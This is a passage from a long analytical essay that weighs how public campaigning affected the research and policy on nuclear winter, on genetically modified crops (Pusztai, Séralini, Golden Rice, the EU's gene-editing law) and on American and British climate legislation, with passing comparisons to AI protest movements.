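Research nearly stopped after the early 1990s and revived in 2007, when several veterans of the first debate, including Toon, modelled a war between India and Pakistan. Their climate models included the oceans and could simulate many years. Scouras and colleagues report that, in the simulations, this much smaller war cooled the world by about 1.25°C for several years and reduced rainfall by a tenth.

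The same group simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Average global temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and was still about 4°C lower after a decade. Coupe and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with a newer model and again found summers below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. These results support the central claim of 1983, and the cold lasts longer than TTAPS calculated. But both simulations assumed the 150 million tonnes, so they don't test whether a war would produce that much soot.

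Scientists at the weapons laboratories have questioned how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a Los Alamos team repeated an earlier study of a war between India and Pakistan with the same attack and climate model, but simulated the fires in detail. Much less soot reached the upper atmosphere in this simulation, and the team found no nuclear winter. The earlier team replied that the simulated fire was unlike one in a densely populated city, because it had too little fuel and did not become a firestorm. In 2020 a Livermore team found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but a faster recovery than in the earlier study.

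Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that since the 1980s university scientists have tended to predict severe cooling, while the laboratories that design nuclear weapons have tended to question it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike makes less sense if the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. There are exceptions, such as Michael MacCracken and John Walton of Livermore, whose 1984 results were consistent with those of TTAPS.

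Congress ordered a new review in 2021, which produced the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It proposed that researchers model four cases, from a single detonation to a war with 2,000 warheads, but it included no model runs and did not predict their effects. It found particularly large uncertainties about fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. Researchers know little, for example, about how much fuel modern cities contain or how rubble burns. The report recommended that different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

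As Ross reads the report, existing studies largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much soot would reach it. He also notes that recent research is less about a threshold and more about what wars of different sizes would do. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

### What the publicity did to the research

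*A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, by the historian Lawrence Badash (2009), treats the science and its popularisation as one story. Badash's former student Hamblin (2012) writes in a review, *The Long Cold Nuclear Winter*, that Badash found the subject personally difficult because he was committed to both scientific objectivity and moral principles. Sagan had much the same conflict and resolved it by speaking out early.

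People who defend announcing the claim to the public first can point to how quickly other scientists corrected the work. Over about eight years, more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia produced eleven comprehensive studies. Congress held hearings and ordered the Pentagon to review the evidence. In late 1986, American agencies burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure it (Science Musings, 1986). Even a critic writing for the Independent Institute acknowledged that the Defense Department had spent millions on follow-up studies and that the detail in one official report had helped opponents find flaws.

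Some of this correction would have happened without the publicity. Congress had held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's paper in September 1982, and the government was already paying for research before the *Parade* article appeared. That research included the National Academies study published in 1985, which warned that climate models could not yet represent in detail how clouds remove smoke. Sagan's campaign probably sped up the correction by making the subject hard for officials to ignore, but nobody can say by how much.

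The damage to the field's reputation is easier to document. Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer", though his main argument was that the science was too uncertain. Scouras and colleagues write that the political quarrel gave some officials an excuse to ignore the findings. Others used the findings to support policies they already wanted. Soviet officials cited nuclear winter as a reason for Washington to accept their arms control proposals, Reagan cited it in support of missile defence, and the Pentagon said it showed the importance of deterrence. Scouras and colleagues found no clear evidence that the findings changed either country's nuclear policy.

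They also found that scientists' views on nuclear winter still closely match their views on nuclear weapons, and they worry that the field is too small to supply independent reviewers. These are real weaknesses, but they are hard to blame on Sagan's article in *Parade*. Researchers were already adding policy recommendations to papers on nuclear war and the ozone layer before the article appeared, and the weapons laboratories would have had an interest in the answer even if he had never written it.

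It is more plausible that publicity reduced the amount of research. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but by their count, publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987. The subject's bad reputation may have contributed, but so may the normal decline of interest in a new idea after the first models had been run. Publicity hurt the field's reputation and probably hastened the correction of its first estimates, but there is little sign that it made the calculations worse. Sagan's public claims were less careful than the *Science* paper, and some of the scientists who corrected them shared his basic conclusion.

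## Campaigns against genetically modified crops

Sagan both studied nuclear winter and campaigned about it, but few of the people who campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops worked in plant science. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, farmers and consumer groups led the campaigns, and most scientists came to disagree with them about whether the food was safe. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88 per cent of American scientists said GM food was safe, compared with 37 per cent of the American public.

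Scientists had less evidence for that confidence when the campaigns took off. In 2000 the toxicologist José Domingo searched for published safety studies and found so few that he titled his letter to *Science* "Health Risks of GM Foods: Many Opinions but Few Data".

### Four objections of unequal strength

Scientists make a GM crop by adding or changing genetic material in the laboratory, usually to give the plant a trait that ordinary breeding could not easily supply. Nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow resist insects, tolerate a herbicide, or do both. Insect-resistant crops produce a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, that kills certain insects that eat the plant. Herbicide-tolerant crops usually survive glyphosate (which Monsanto sold as Roundup), so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. By 2015 GM crops covered about 12 per cent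 of the world's planted cropland.

The fullest review of the evidence is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Its committee of 20 declined to judge the technology as a whole, because plants that kill insects have different effects from plants that tolerate weedkiller. Objections to these crops also need separate answers.

The best-known objection, that GM food harms the people who eat it, has the least evidence to support it. The committee concluded that GM food had not harmed animals in feeding experiments, and that the health of farm livestock had not worsened after GM crops were added to their feed. It also compared North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with Britain and western Europe, where they ate little. Cancer rates had changed in similar ways in both places, and the data did not support a link with obesity, diabetes, kidney disease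 or allergies. Many of the feeding experiments used too few animals, and a comparison of whole populations could miss a small effect, though it would be much less likely to miss an epidemic.

Harm to wildlife depends on the trait. Fields of Bt crops tended to have a greater variety of insects than fields of ordinary crops sprayed with insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops are more worrying because spraying them can kill weeds that feed insects and birds. The committee found a similar variety of weeds in GM and ordinary fields in the United States. In British government trials published in 2003, however, researchers divided about 60 fields each of beet, oilseed rape and maize in half and sowed a GM variety on one side. The GM side had fewer weeds and butterflies in beet and oilseed rape, but more weeds in maize. The weedkillers and the timing of the spraying caused these differences, not the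 inserted genes.

Campaigners were largely right to doubt that herbicide-tolerant crops would reduce farmers' use of chemicals. Farmers used less herbicide per hectare at first, but the National Academies found that the reductions mostly did not last. In many places farmers relied on glyphosate so heavily that weeds evolved resistance to it. Seed companies then sold crops that also tolerate dicamba, an older herbicide that drifts easily and damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of American soybeans in 2017. Total herbicide use is a poor guide to harm, though, because some herbicides are much more toxic per kilogram than others. Bt maize and cotton did reduce insecticide spraying.

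Experts still disagree about whether glyphosate itself causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, and the European Food Safety Authority soon afterwards judged a cancer risk unlikely. Monsanto made the evidence harder to trust. In 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, because court documents suggested that company employees had helped write it without being credited.

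The objection to corporate control is mostly legal and economic. The committee found that institutions that can afford lawyers can use patents to restrict small farmers and plant breeders, whether or not the crop is GM. In the United States and Brazil, the supply of non-GM seed had shrunk where GM varieties became common. Most farmers who adopted the main GM crops had still benefited, although poor smallholders needed credit and access to markets for the gains to last.

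The campaign's better-supported claims therefore did little to justify its main demand, which was to keep GM crops out of fields and shops. Resistant weeds are a reason to regulate spraying, and concentrated ownership of seeds is a reason to change patent or competition law. A blanket ban might even strengthen the largest companies if only they could afford the years of testing needed to win an exception. The demand would have made most sense if genetic modification were dangerous in itself, but there was very little evidence that it was.

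### Potatoes, butterflies and rats

Much of the public alarm came from three studies. The first was by Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, who was testing potatoes engineered to produce a snowdrop protein that deters insects. In August 1998, before publishing the work, he said on British television that rats fed these potatoes had grown slightly less than normal and had weaker immune systems. He added that it was very unfair to use the public as guinea pigs. His institute suspended him and did not renew his contract, which looked like a cover-up.

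In February 1999 about twenty scientists signed a statement supporting Pusztai. British newspapers soon ran many stories about "Frankenstein foods", and campaigners demanded a moratorium. The campaign site GMWatch still offers recordings of interviews with him.

*The Lancet* published part of the work that October. For ten days, groups of six rats ate GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the snowdrop protein added. The gut lining changed in some of the rats that ate GM potatoes, and adding the protein to ordinary potatoes did not reproduce all of the changes. Pusztai and his co-author Stanley Ewen therefore suspected the genetic modification itself. But the groups were small, and the GM potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in general composition, which could also have affected the gut. The Royal Society had reviewed the available data in June and said that nobody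 should draw conclusions from them.

Other scientists identified the faults in Pusztai's experiment within a year, but they were slower to adopt the strengths of its design. In 2007 a team that included Danish researchers fed rats GM rice containing the same snowdrop protein. They saw no effects they considered harmful, but said they could not establish that the rice was safe without a group that ate ordinary rice with the protein added. Pusztai had included an equivalent group in his experiment.

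The butterfly study was more careful, and its claims were narrower. Maize pollen blows onto milkweed, the only food of monarch caterpillars, and the pollen of Bt maize can contain the insecticidal protein. In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that they had dusted milkweed leaves with pollen and put caterpillars on them. After four days, 56 per cent of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen were alive, compared with all of those on leaves with ordinary pollen or none. The team had judged the amount of pollen by eye and tested a single variety of maize. Losey warned against drawing conclusions about wild monarchs from this result.

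Campaigners were less cautious, and some marched dressed as monarch butterflies, including at that year's Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization. The European Commission put the approval of a new Bt maize on hold.

Researchers in the United States and Canada then counted the pollen grains on milkweed in and around maize fields, tested several types of Bt maize, and recorded how many caterpillars were present when pollen was falling, none of which Losey's team had done. The American government and the seed companies shared the cost. In 2001 the researchers published their results together and concluded that the risk to monarch populations was negligible. Pollen from the common types had no immediate toxic effect at the densities caterpillars would meet in a field. One older type was much more poisonous, but it made up less than 2 per cent of the maize crop and was being phased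 out.

The same research pointed to a more plausible danger. Many monarchs bred on milkweed growing inside maize fields, and herbicide-tolerant crops made it easy for farmers to kill that milkweed. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser, who had worked on the 2001 papers, estimated in 2013 that the American Midwest had lost 58 per cent of its milkweed in about a decade. The National Academies found that nobody had shown that glyphosate was the cause of the monarchs' decline, but that researchers had not agreed to rule it out. A 2019 study of museum specimens suggested that the decline began around 1950, long before GM crops, although other ecologists doubt that such collections can show this.

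The reaction to Losey's study is the best example in this dispute of public alarm leading to better science. Protesters' monarch costumes were misleading about the danger of pollen, but within about two years ecologists knew far more about monarchs in farmland, and some of what they learned was evidence against herbicide-tolerant crops.

The rat study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues in France was worse, and he went much further than Sagan in managing the publicity. In September 2012 they reported the results of a two-year study of 200 rats in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They said that rats given the herbicide Roundup, maize engineered to tolerate it, or both developed more tumours and died earlier than untreated rats. But each group had only ten rats, and there was only one untreated group of each sex. The strain often develops tumours in old age without any treatment, so a few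 extra tumours in a group of ten could easily be chance. Rats that ate more of the maize also did not consistently do worse than rats that ate less.

Journalists could see Séralini's 2012 paper early only if they agreed not to consult outside experts before publication. Many of the first reports therefore included no independent criticism, and they carried photographs of rats with large tumours. Séralini released a book the same month, and a French magazine announced on its cover that GM foods were poison. Kenya banned GM imports that November and kept the ban until 2022.

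European and French safety agencies rejected the paper's conclusions within weeks. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, saying it had found no fraud but the results were inconclusive. This was an odd reason, since journals often publish inconclusive results. Documents released in 2017 during lawsuits against Monsanto showed that the journal's editor had signed a consulting agreement with the company. He told *The New York Times* that he was not under contract when he retracted the paper. Another journal republished the study in 2014 without a new scientific review.

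European governments then paid for better experiments. One fed the maize Séralini had tested to groups of 50 rats of each sex for two years and found no harm. The field corrected the error, but governments had to spend a lot of money testing a hypothesis that few toxicologists thought likely. The National Academies recommended this kind of follow-up when early results are unclear and the study design was reasonable, and Séralini's design was barely reasonable.

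The European Union made its testing rules less sensible in 2013, when it required a 90-day rat study for new GM crops, although its own food safety authority had advised one only where there was a specific reason for concern.

### How Europe's market closed

Harrison's *Go Mobilize?*, based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, traces how protest contributed to Europe's moratorium on GM crops. Activists had questioned the crops since the 1980s with little response, and most people had not heard of GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

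Two events that had little to do with GM crops set this off. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, and in February 1997 scientists in Edinburgh announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event was evidence that GM soya was unsafe, but British ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, so shoppers had some reason to discount the next official assurance about food. GM crops also began to arrive in 1996, and newspaper coverage became more frequent and more hostile.

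Harrison found no demonstrations against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The campaigners drew their strength from shoppers, who had nothing obvious to gain from the new ingredients and could easily buy something else. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and pressured supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains and manufacturers followed by the spring of 1999.

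Politicians had begun to act before the supermarkets did. In 1997 several European countries banned GM crops that the EU had approved. Green parties later sat in the governments of France and Germany, and a few national governments could delay decisions for the whole EU. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops until the rules were stricter. Harrison dates the resulting moratorium from 1999 to 2002, though the EU did not approve another GM crop until 2004. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

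This is much stronger evidence than the nuclear freeze that mobilization can change policy. A rich industry wanted to sell the crops and the EU's scientific advisers had generally cleared them, but campaigners still closed most of the market within about three years. The case also shows the danger that campaigns can change policy without good evidence. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. Harrison agrees that Europe over-regulated GM crops, and says the study compares the circumstances protesters faced and does not judge how well they reasoned.

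Harrison also concluded that stories about injustice mobilise the public, whereas reasoned arguments about risk do not. Opponents of GM crops thought mainly about whether the technology was morally acceptable, and their villain was Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". Harrison therefore advised AI protesters to stop quoting probabilities of extinction and to object to a few company heads making the decision for everybody. This advice is based on theories of social movements and a reading of one campaign, since nobody tested the two kinds of message against each other. It threatens the quality of protesters' arguments less than it may seem to, because in the GM dispute the complaint about corporate power was better supported than the complaint about poisoned food.

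Some activists destroyed experimental crops. One survey of 50 such actions in Britain found that 33 were covert, so their purpose cannot have been publicity. The attacks made experiments more expensive, with security for a single British trial of GM wheat costing an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The moratorium must account for part of that fall, because companies had less reason to test crops they could not sell.

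In July 1999 Greenpeace volunteers cut down GM maize that was part of the British government's farm trials, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The trials went on to produce some of the best evidence that herbicide-tolerant crops can harm wildlife. Destroying trial crops was the most direct damage to experts' own work in the dispute, because nobody can collect data from an uprooted field, whereas other researchers' data can correct a biased researcher's findings.

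### What strong opponents know

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of more than 2,000 adults in the United States, France and Germany. Participants rated how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then took a true-or-false test on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the better they thought they understood it and the worse they did on the test.

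If strong opponents think they already understand the subject, they are unlikely to look for corrections. This would help explain why the claim about food safety survived so much contrary evidence. But the study surveyed each person only once, so it cannot show whether ignorance leads to opposition or whether joining a campaign makes people overconfident. More than 90 per cent of respondents opposed GM food to some degree, so the main comparison was between strong and mild opponents.

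The test also covered only some of the relevant knowledge. A farmer can know a great deal about seed contracts and resistant weeds but fail a quiz on genetics. The respondents were members of the public, and the people who write campaign reports may be much better informed. Fernbach and colleagues found the same pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, so the pattern isn't a general rule about people who reject a scientific consensus.

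### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. Ngo blamed environmentalists for holding up the crop, a common charge. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to stop opposing Golden Rice.

Campaigners are responsible for only part of the delay to Golden Rice. Opponents protested for years and tore up at least one trial plot before the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) received permission for commercial growing in July 2021. Plant breeding was also slow. The version that scientists announced in 2000 contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use. A better one followed in 2005, but breeders later had to abandon a promising line because it yielded poorly in the field.

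The campaigners' role since then is much clearer. MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace had sent a joint letter of protest in April 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals' decision *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038*. In October 2022 they and others went to court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit on 17 April 2024. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of Golden Rice and of a Bt eggplant, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported. That August the court confined its order to those two crops.

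No crop could meet a standard of full certainty. The National Academies noted that knowledge of any food's health effects is limited, whatever breeding method produced it. If the court asked what might happen when farmers grow Golden Rice but gave little thought to children who lack vitamin A, it also weighed only one side of the risk. The number of these children the rice would help is uncertain, since that depends on whether farmers plant it and families eat it.

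In late 2024, PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. A year later, the ban was still in force while the court reviewed it, as the Manila Bulletin reported in *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to help farmers adopt the two crops had stopped.

Despite the case, Philippine regulators approved another GM rice variety for commercial growing in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). The variety, HIZ039, is high in iron and zinc. ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology and also tries to influence decision-makers directly. That autumn, it and an industry association held a two-day event on crop biotechnology for Philippine judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, with a visit to a seed plant.

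MASIPAG wants the new rice suspended too. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), one of its officers warned that GM crops owned by corporations would replace traditional seeds. That worry is reasonable for much GM seed, such as Monsanto's soya, but a slogan against corporate seed does not fit this rice, which PhilRice developed with the International Rice Research Institute, a non-profit organisation. MASIPAG also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages. This is largely true, and a good reason not to expect too much of the rice, but it does little to justify forbidding it.

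### Europe's law on new genomic techniques

Since the moratorium, scientists have learned to edit a plant's existing genes precisely, often without adding any from another species. In 2018, in a case brought by a French farmers' union and other groups, the EU's highest court ruled that the strict GM rules covered plants edited this way. The European Parliament gave final approval to looser rules on 17 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*, 2026).

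Under the law, plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have checked that they qualify, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. The rules apply two years after the law enters into force, so breeders cannot use the easier route until about mid-2028.

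At Parliament's request, the law bars plants engineered to tolerate a herbicide or produce an insecticide from that route. Excluding herbicide-tolerant plants follows one of the campaigners' better arguments, but excluding insecticidal plants is harder to justify, given the evidence that Bt crops generally reduced spraying and left more kinds of insects in the field. The law has not ended the argument about corporate control either. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, lists patents among the matters still in dispute.

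In October 2026 GMWatch's *Review 606* conceded that the industry had won looser rules for "new GMOs", first in Britain and then in the EU, but noted that it had failed to roll back the restrictions on older ones. Those restrictions have lasted many years longer than the studies that helped bring them about. GMWatch is campaigning against gene-edited plants much as it did against the earlier crops. Leicht's worry that a movement gets stuck with its original demand fits this campaign fairly well. It opposed plants because of the technique used to make them, and it still does, even though the technique has changed and most of the credible harms depended on the plant's traits.

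## Climate: a failed insider bargain, mass protest and the twelve-year deadline

Nearly all climate scientists agree with climate campaigners that burning coal, oil and gas is warming the planet, whereas most scientists disagreed with opponents of GM food. The American climate campaigns also allow a rough comparison of methods. Environmental groups backed by hundreds of millions of dollars first sought a law through private bargaining, and younger activists turned to mass protest some years after that failed.

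### The bargain behind the 2009 bill

Under a cap-and-trade system, the government caps the tonnes of carbon dioxide the economy may emit each year, issues that number of permits, and lowers the cap over time. A company must hold a permit for every tonne it emits. If one company can cut a tonne for $10 and another would have to spend $50, the first will make the cut and sell its spare permit to the second. The country then meets the cap more cheaply than if both had to make the same cuts.

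American environmentalists had good reason to think they could get such a law by negotiating with business. In 1990 Congress had set up a similar market for the pollution that causes acid rain, with support from the Environmental Defense Fund, an electricity executive and a Republican White House. Emissions fell further and at a lower cost than expected. In 2007 several large environmental groups and the heads of more than two dozen companies formed the US Climate Action Partnership to repeat the success. They spent two years settling details such as which industries would get free permits, and published their plan in January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office.

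Theda Skocpol argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the bargain was lopsided. A company could help shape the bill to minimize its own costs while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups could not hedge in this way. They needed an agreement more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions.

The House of Representatives passed the resulting Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009. It would have cut American emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020, and to 83 per cent below it by 2050. In the Senate, opponents could block any bill that lacked the support of 60 of the 100 senators. No version came close to that number, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader gave up trying to pass one.

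### Why the bill failed

Skocpol, a political scientist, thinks the bill failed because it lacked organised public support. She compared it with Obama's health insurance reform, which became law in March 2010 under the same Congress and in the same recession. Supporters of that reform had put $47 million into Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups that could lobby members of Congress in their own districts. Climate campaigners spent more, but mostly on negotiations and on advertisements that promised green jobs without explaining the policy. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 per cent of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

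The network proved useful in January 2010, when a Republican won a Senate seat in Massachusetts and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. Its members dropped their favourite demand, a public insurance plan, and pressed nervous Democrats to pass the rest of the health bill. Nobody did the same for the climate bill. Greenpeace and other groups outside the partnership had always disliked its concessions, and some opposed the final drafts.

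Many of the environmentalists Skocpol interviewed blamed the climate bill's failure on the recession or on Obama's decision to put health reform first. She replied that the recession had not stopped health reform, and that the White House had rounded up House votes for the climate bill months before it did so for health reform.

Corporate lobbying is a better rival explanation. Kyle Meng reports in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. He and Ashwin Rode identified which companies stood to lose by comparing share prices with a betting market on the bill's passage. If a company's shares fell when the odds of passage rose, investors evidently expected the law to hurt it. The expected losers lobbied more effectively than the expected winners, and Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying overall reduced the bill's chances by 13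 percentage points. That estimate depends on a theoretical model of lobbying, and it is too small to explain the bill's failure alone.

The Senate vote count is a harder problem for Skocpol's argument. Health reformers could pass their bill with only Democratic votes, partly because budget rules let the Senate approve the final changes by a simple majority. In April 2009 senators had voted 67 to 31 against using the same procedure for cap and trade. Some Democrats from coal and oil states were never going to support the bill, so it needed Republican votes, and a network of unions and liberal community groups would have had little influence over Republicans. Comparing the two bills cannot show that such a network would have saved cap and trade.

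Her evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that organised voters can wreck a bargain among insiders. In the summer of 2009 Tea Party protesters confronted House members who had voted for the bill. About 900 local Tea Party groups eventually formed, and they helped unseat Republicans who were willing to compromise. Senator John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, faced a challenge from the right in 2010 and stopped supporting cap-and-trade. His behaviour fits PauseAI's theory that politicians wait for organised voters, although in this case those voters opposed action. The rainfall study of Tea Party rallies supports the same conclusion.

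### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, fired a rifle at the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 Senate campaign advertisement. By 2022 his party could not pass a climate law without his vote.

Meanwhile, a mass movement had appeared. In November 2018 young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, to demand a Green New Deal, a rapid switch to clean energy with guaranteed jobs. Two years later Varshini Prakash, who led Sunrise, sat on a task force that advised Joe Biden's presidential campaign. Biden then raised his planned climate spending from $1.7 trillion over ten years to $2 trillion over four.

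The law that Biden signed in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, was much smaller. It offered about $370 billion for energy and climate, largely as tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories. It contained no cap on emissions and no jobs guarantee, and it required the government to keep offering land and seabed to oil and gas companies. In Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise Response to IRA Passage* (2022), Prakash called the law "a forced compromise between corporate oil lobbyists and young people".

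The best argument that the movement caused the law is that Democrats came to give climate a higher priority. In 2010 they saved health reform but let climate legislation fail. In 2022 climate was the largest item in a bill they passed without any Republican votes. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate, jobs, and growth* credits a broad coalition, and Sunrise was a vocal part of it. But Manchin rejected a larger version of the bill, then settled the final text in private with the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer.

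Little in the law came from demands that only the movement had made, either. The United States had subsidised wind power through tax credits since 1992, and in 2010 researchers at two Washington think tanks proposed spending $25 billion a year on clean energy innovation. The law left out guaranteed jobs, which were the movement's own idea. Protest probably made a large climate law more likely, but insiders decided what was in it.

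Activists proved more flexible than Leicht would predict. In *A High-Stakes Dance with Social Movements*, Mulholland recalls that she wrote "We. Won't. Settle." after joining the sit-in at Pelosi's office. She writes that when Schumer and Manchin announced their deal, "settling felt like a miracle". Her former colleagues were still arguing about what kind of victory it was, so she cannot speak for all of them.

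Democrats had hoped that Republicans would keep the law because many of the new factories were in Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The budget law ended the credits for electric cars that September. New wind and solar projects could still qualify only if they began construction within a year or were running by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their support for longer, and a few Republican senators removed a proposed tax on wind and solar power.

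Neither the protesters nor the factory owners prevented the repeal. Skocpol had warned in 2013 that climate policy needed to offer ordinary people something concrete, and she was interested in a plan to return permit revenue to citizens each year. A year after the Inflation Reduction Act passed, 71 per cent of Americans in a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll had heard little or nothing about it, which made them unlikely to march in defence of its tax credits.

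### British protests and the net-zero target

Extinction Rebellion, a British group that uses civil disobedience, blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week in April 2019. On 1 May the House of Commons approved a motion from the opposition Labour Party declaring a climate emergency, which met one of the group's three demands, according to Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail*. The motion did not oblige the government to act.

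Eight weeks later Britain adopted a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning it would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted. The process had begun before the protests, although the timing makes them look responsible. Ministers asked their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, about a net-zero target in mid-October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's first public action. The committee recommended 2050, and Parliament adopted that date rather than the 2025 deadline Extinction Rebellion wanted.

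Harrison's estimate that protest contributed 40 to 70 percentage points to British climate policy in 2019 therefore looks too high for the target, though it may be about right for the emergency motion. The protests could still have helped the law pass quickly. An older campaign also deserves some credit, since Friends of the Earth had spent three years mobilising the public for the Climate Change Act of 2008, which created the committee.

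Members of Parliament (MPs) talked about climate more. Political scientists who followed 553 MPs found that the group posted about 6 tweets a day on the subject in 2017 and 2018, and 34 a day in 2019. Speeches in Parliament that mentioned climate rose from 1 to 3.6 a day.

To find out whether protest was the reason, the researchers looked at Fridays for Future, the school strikes Greta Thunberg started in Sweden. They compared MPs who had a strike in their constituency with MPs who had none at that time. A local strike produced about one extra climate tweet for every five MPs that day, and fewer afterwards. They found no clear effect on speeches in Parliament, even when they included the next day it met.

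The comparison is careful, but it removes anything that affected all MPs at once. If a huge march in London led the national news and changed how every MP spoke, the method would not detect it. Research described by Oxford Population Health looked at the national picture and found that between 2017 and 2022, arguments for climate action became more common in British parliamentary debates when major protests took place. Arguments for delay also became more common, often in reply. The researchers credit the protests with influencing the net-zero law. But a national rise in debate can have many causes, and in this case the request to the committee came first.

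Elections offer some evidence of a larger effect. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) found that Fridays for Future protests increased support for Green parties in the 2019 European elections. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) also cites research suggesting that protest makes American politicians more likely to act on what the public already wants. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in that conclusion. If correct, the conclusion would help explain why Parliament was so receptive to British protesters, since most voters and all the main parties already favoured action. That agreement has since weakened, and in 2025 the Conservatives, who had passed the net-zero law, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

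### Did campaigning divide the American parties?

Congress had split along party lines over the environment long before the school strikes began. Skocpol tracked the parties with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The average Democrat scored 29 points more than the average Republican in 1990, 63.5 points more in 2000 and 73.5 points more in 2010. The gap grew mostly in the 1990s, and ordinary voters divided much more slowly.

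Skocpol blames conservative think tanks and media. She cites a study that found 130 of 141 books disputing environmental dangers had links to such think tanks. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) gives a different account. It combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage, and found that messages from Democratic politicians were associated with growing doubt about climate science, including among Republicans. An experiment with 3,000 Americans supported the idea that people react against the other party's leaders. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is little evidence of industry misinformation reaching the public directly.

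These accounts agree that people took their views from political leaders and the media. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, the pattern should have been the same for both.

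Al Gore is the hardest case to classify, because he was both a campaigner and a former Democratic vice-president. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26 per cent in March 2004 to 41 per cent in March 2007, and Republicans became more concerned too. Fox News then turned sharply against Gore and climate scientists, and Republicans' doubts increased. The film seems to have persuaded people in both parties at first, but having Gore as its presenter made the cause easy to attack as a Democratic one. This is consistent with the experiments on trust, in which open partisanship damaged trust more than most policy advocacy did.

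### How 2030 became a deadline

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body through which scientists assess published research for governments. In October 2018 it released a special report on 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, the more ambitious of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Governments had asked for the report, and small island states had pressed hardest for the lower limit. Few scientists had studied that limit in detail before governments asked about it.

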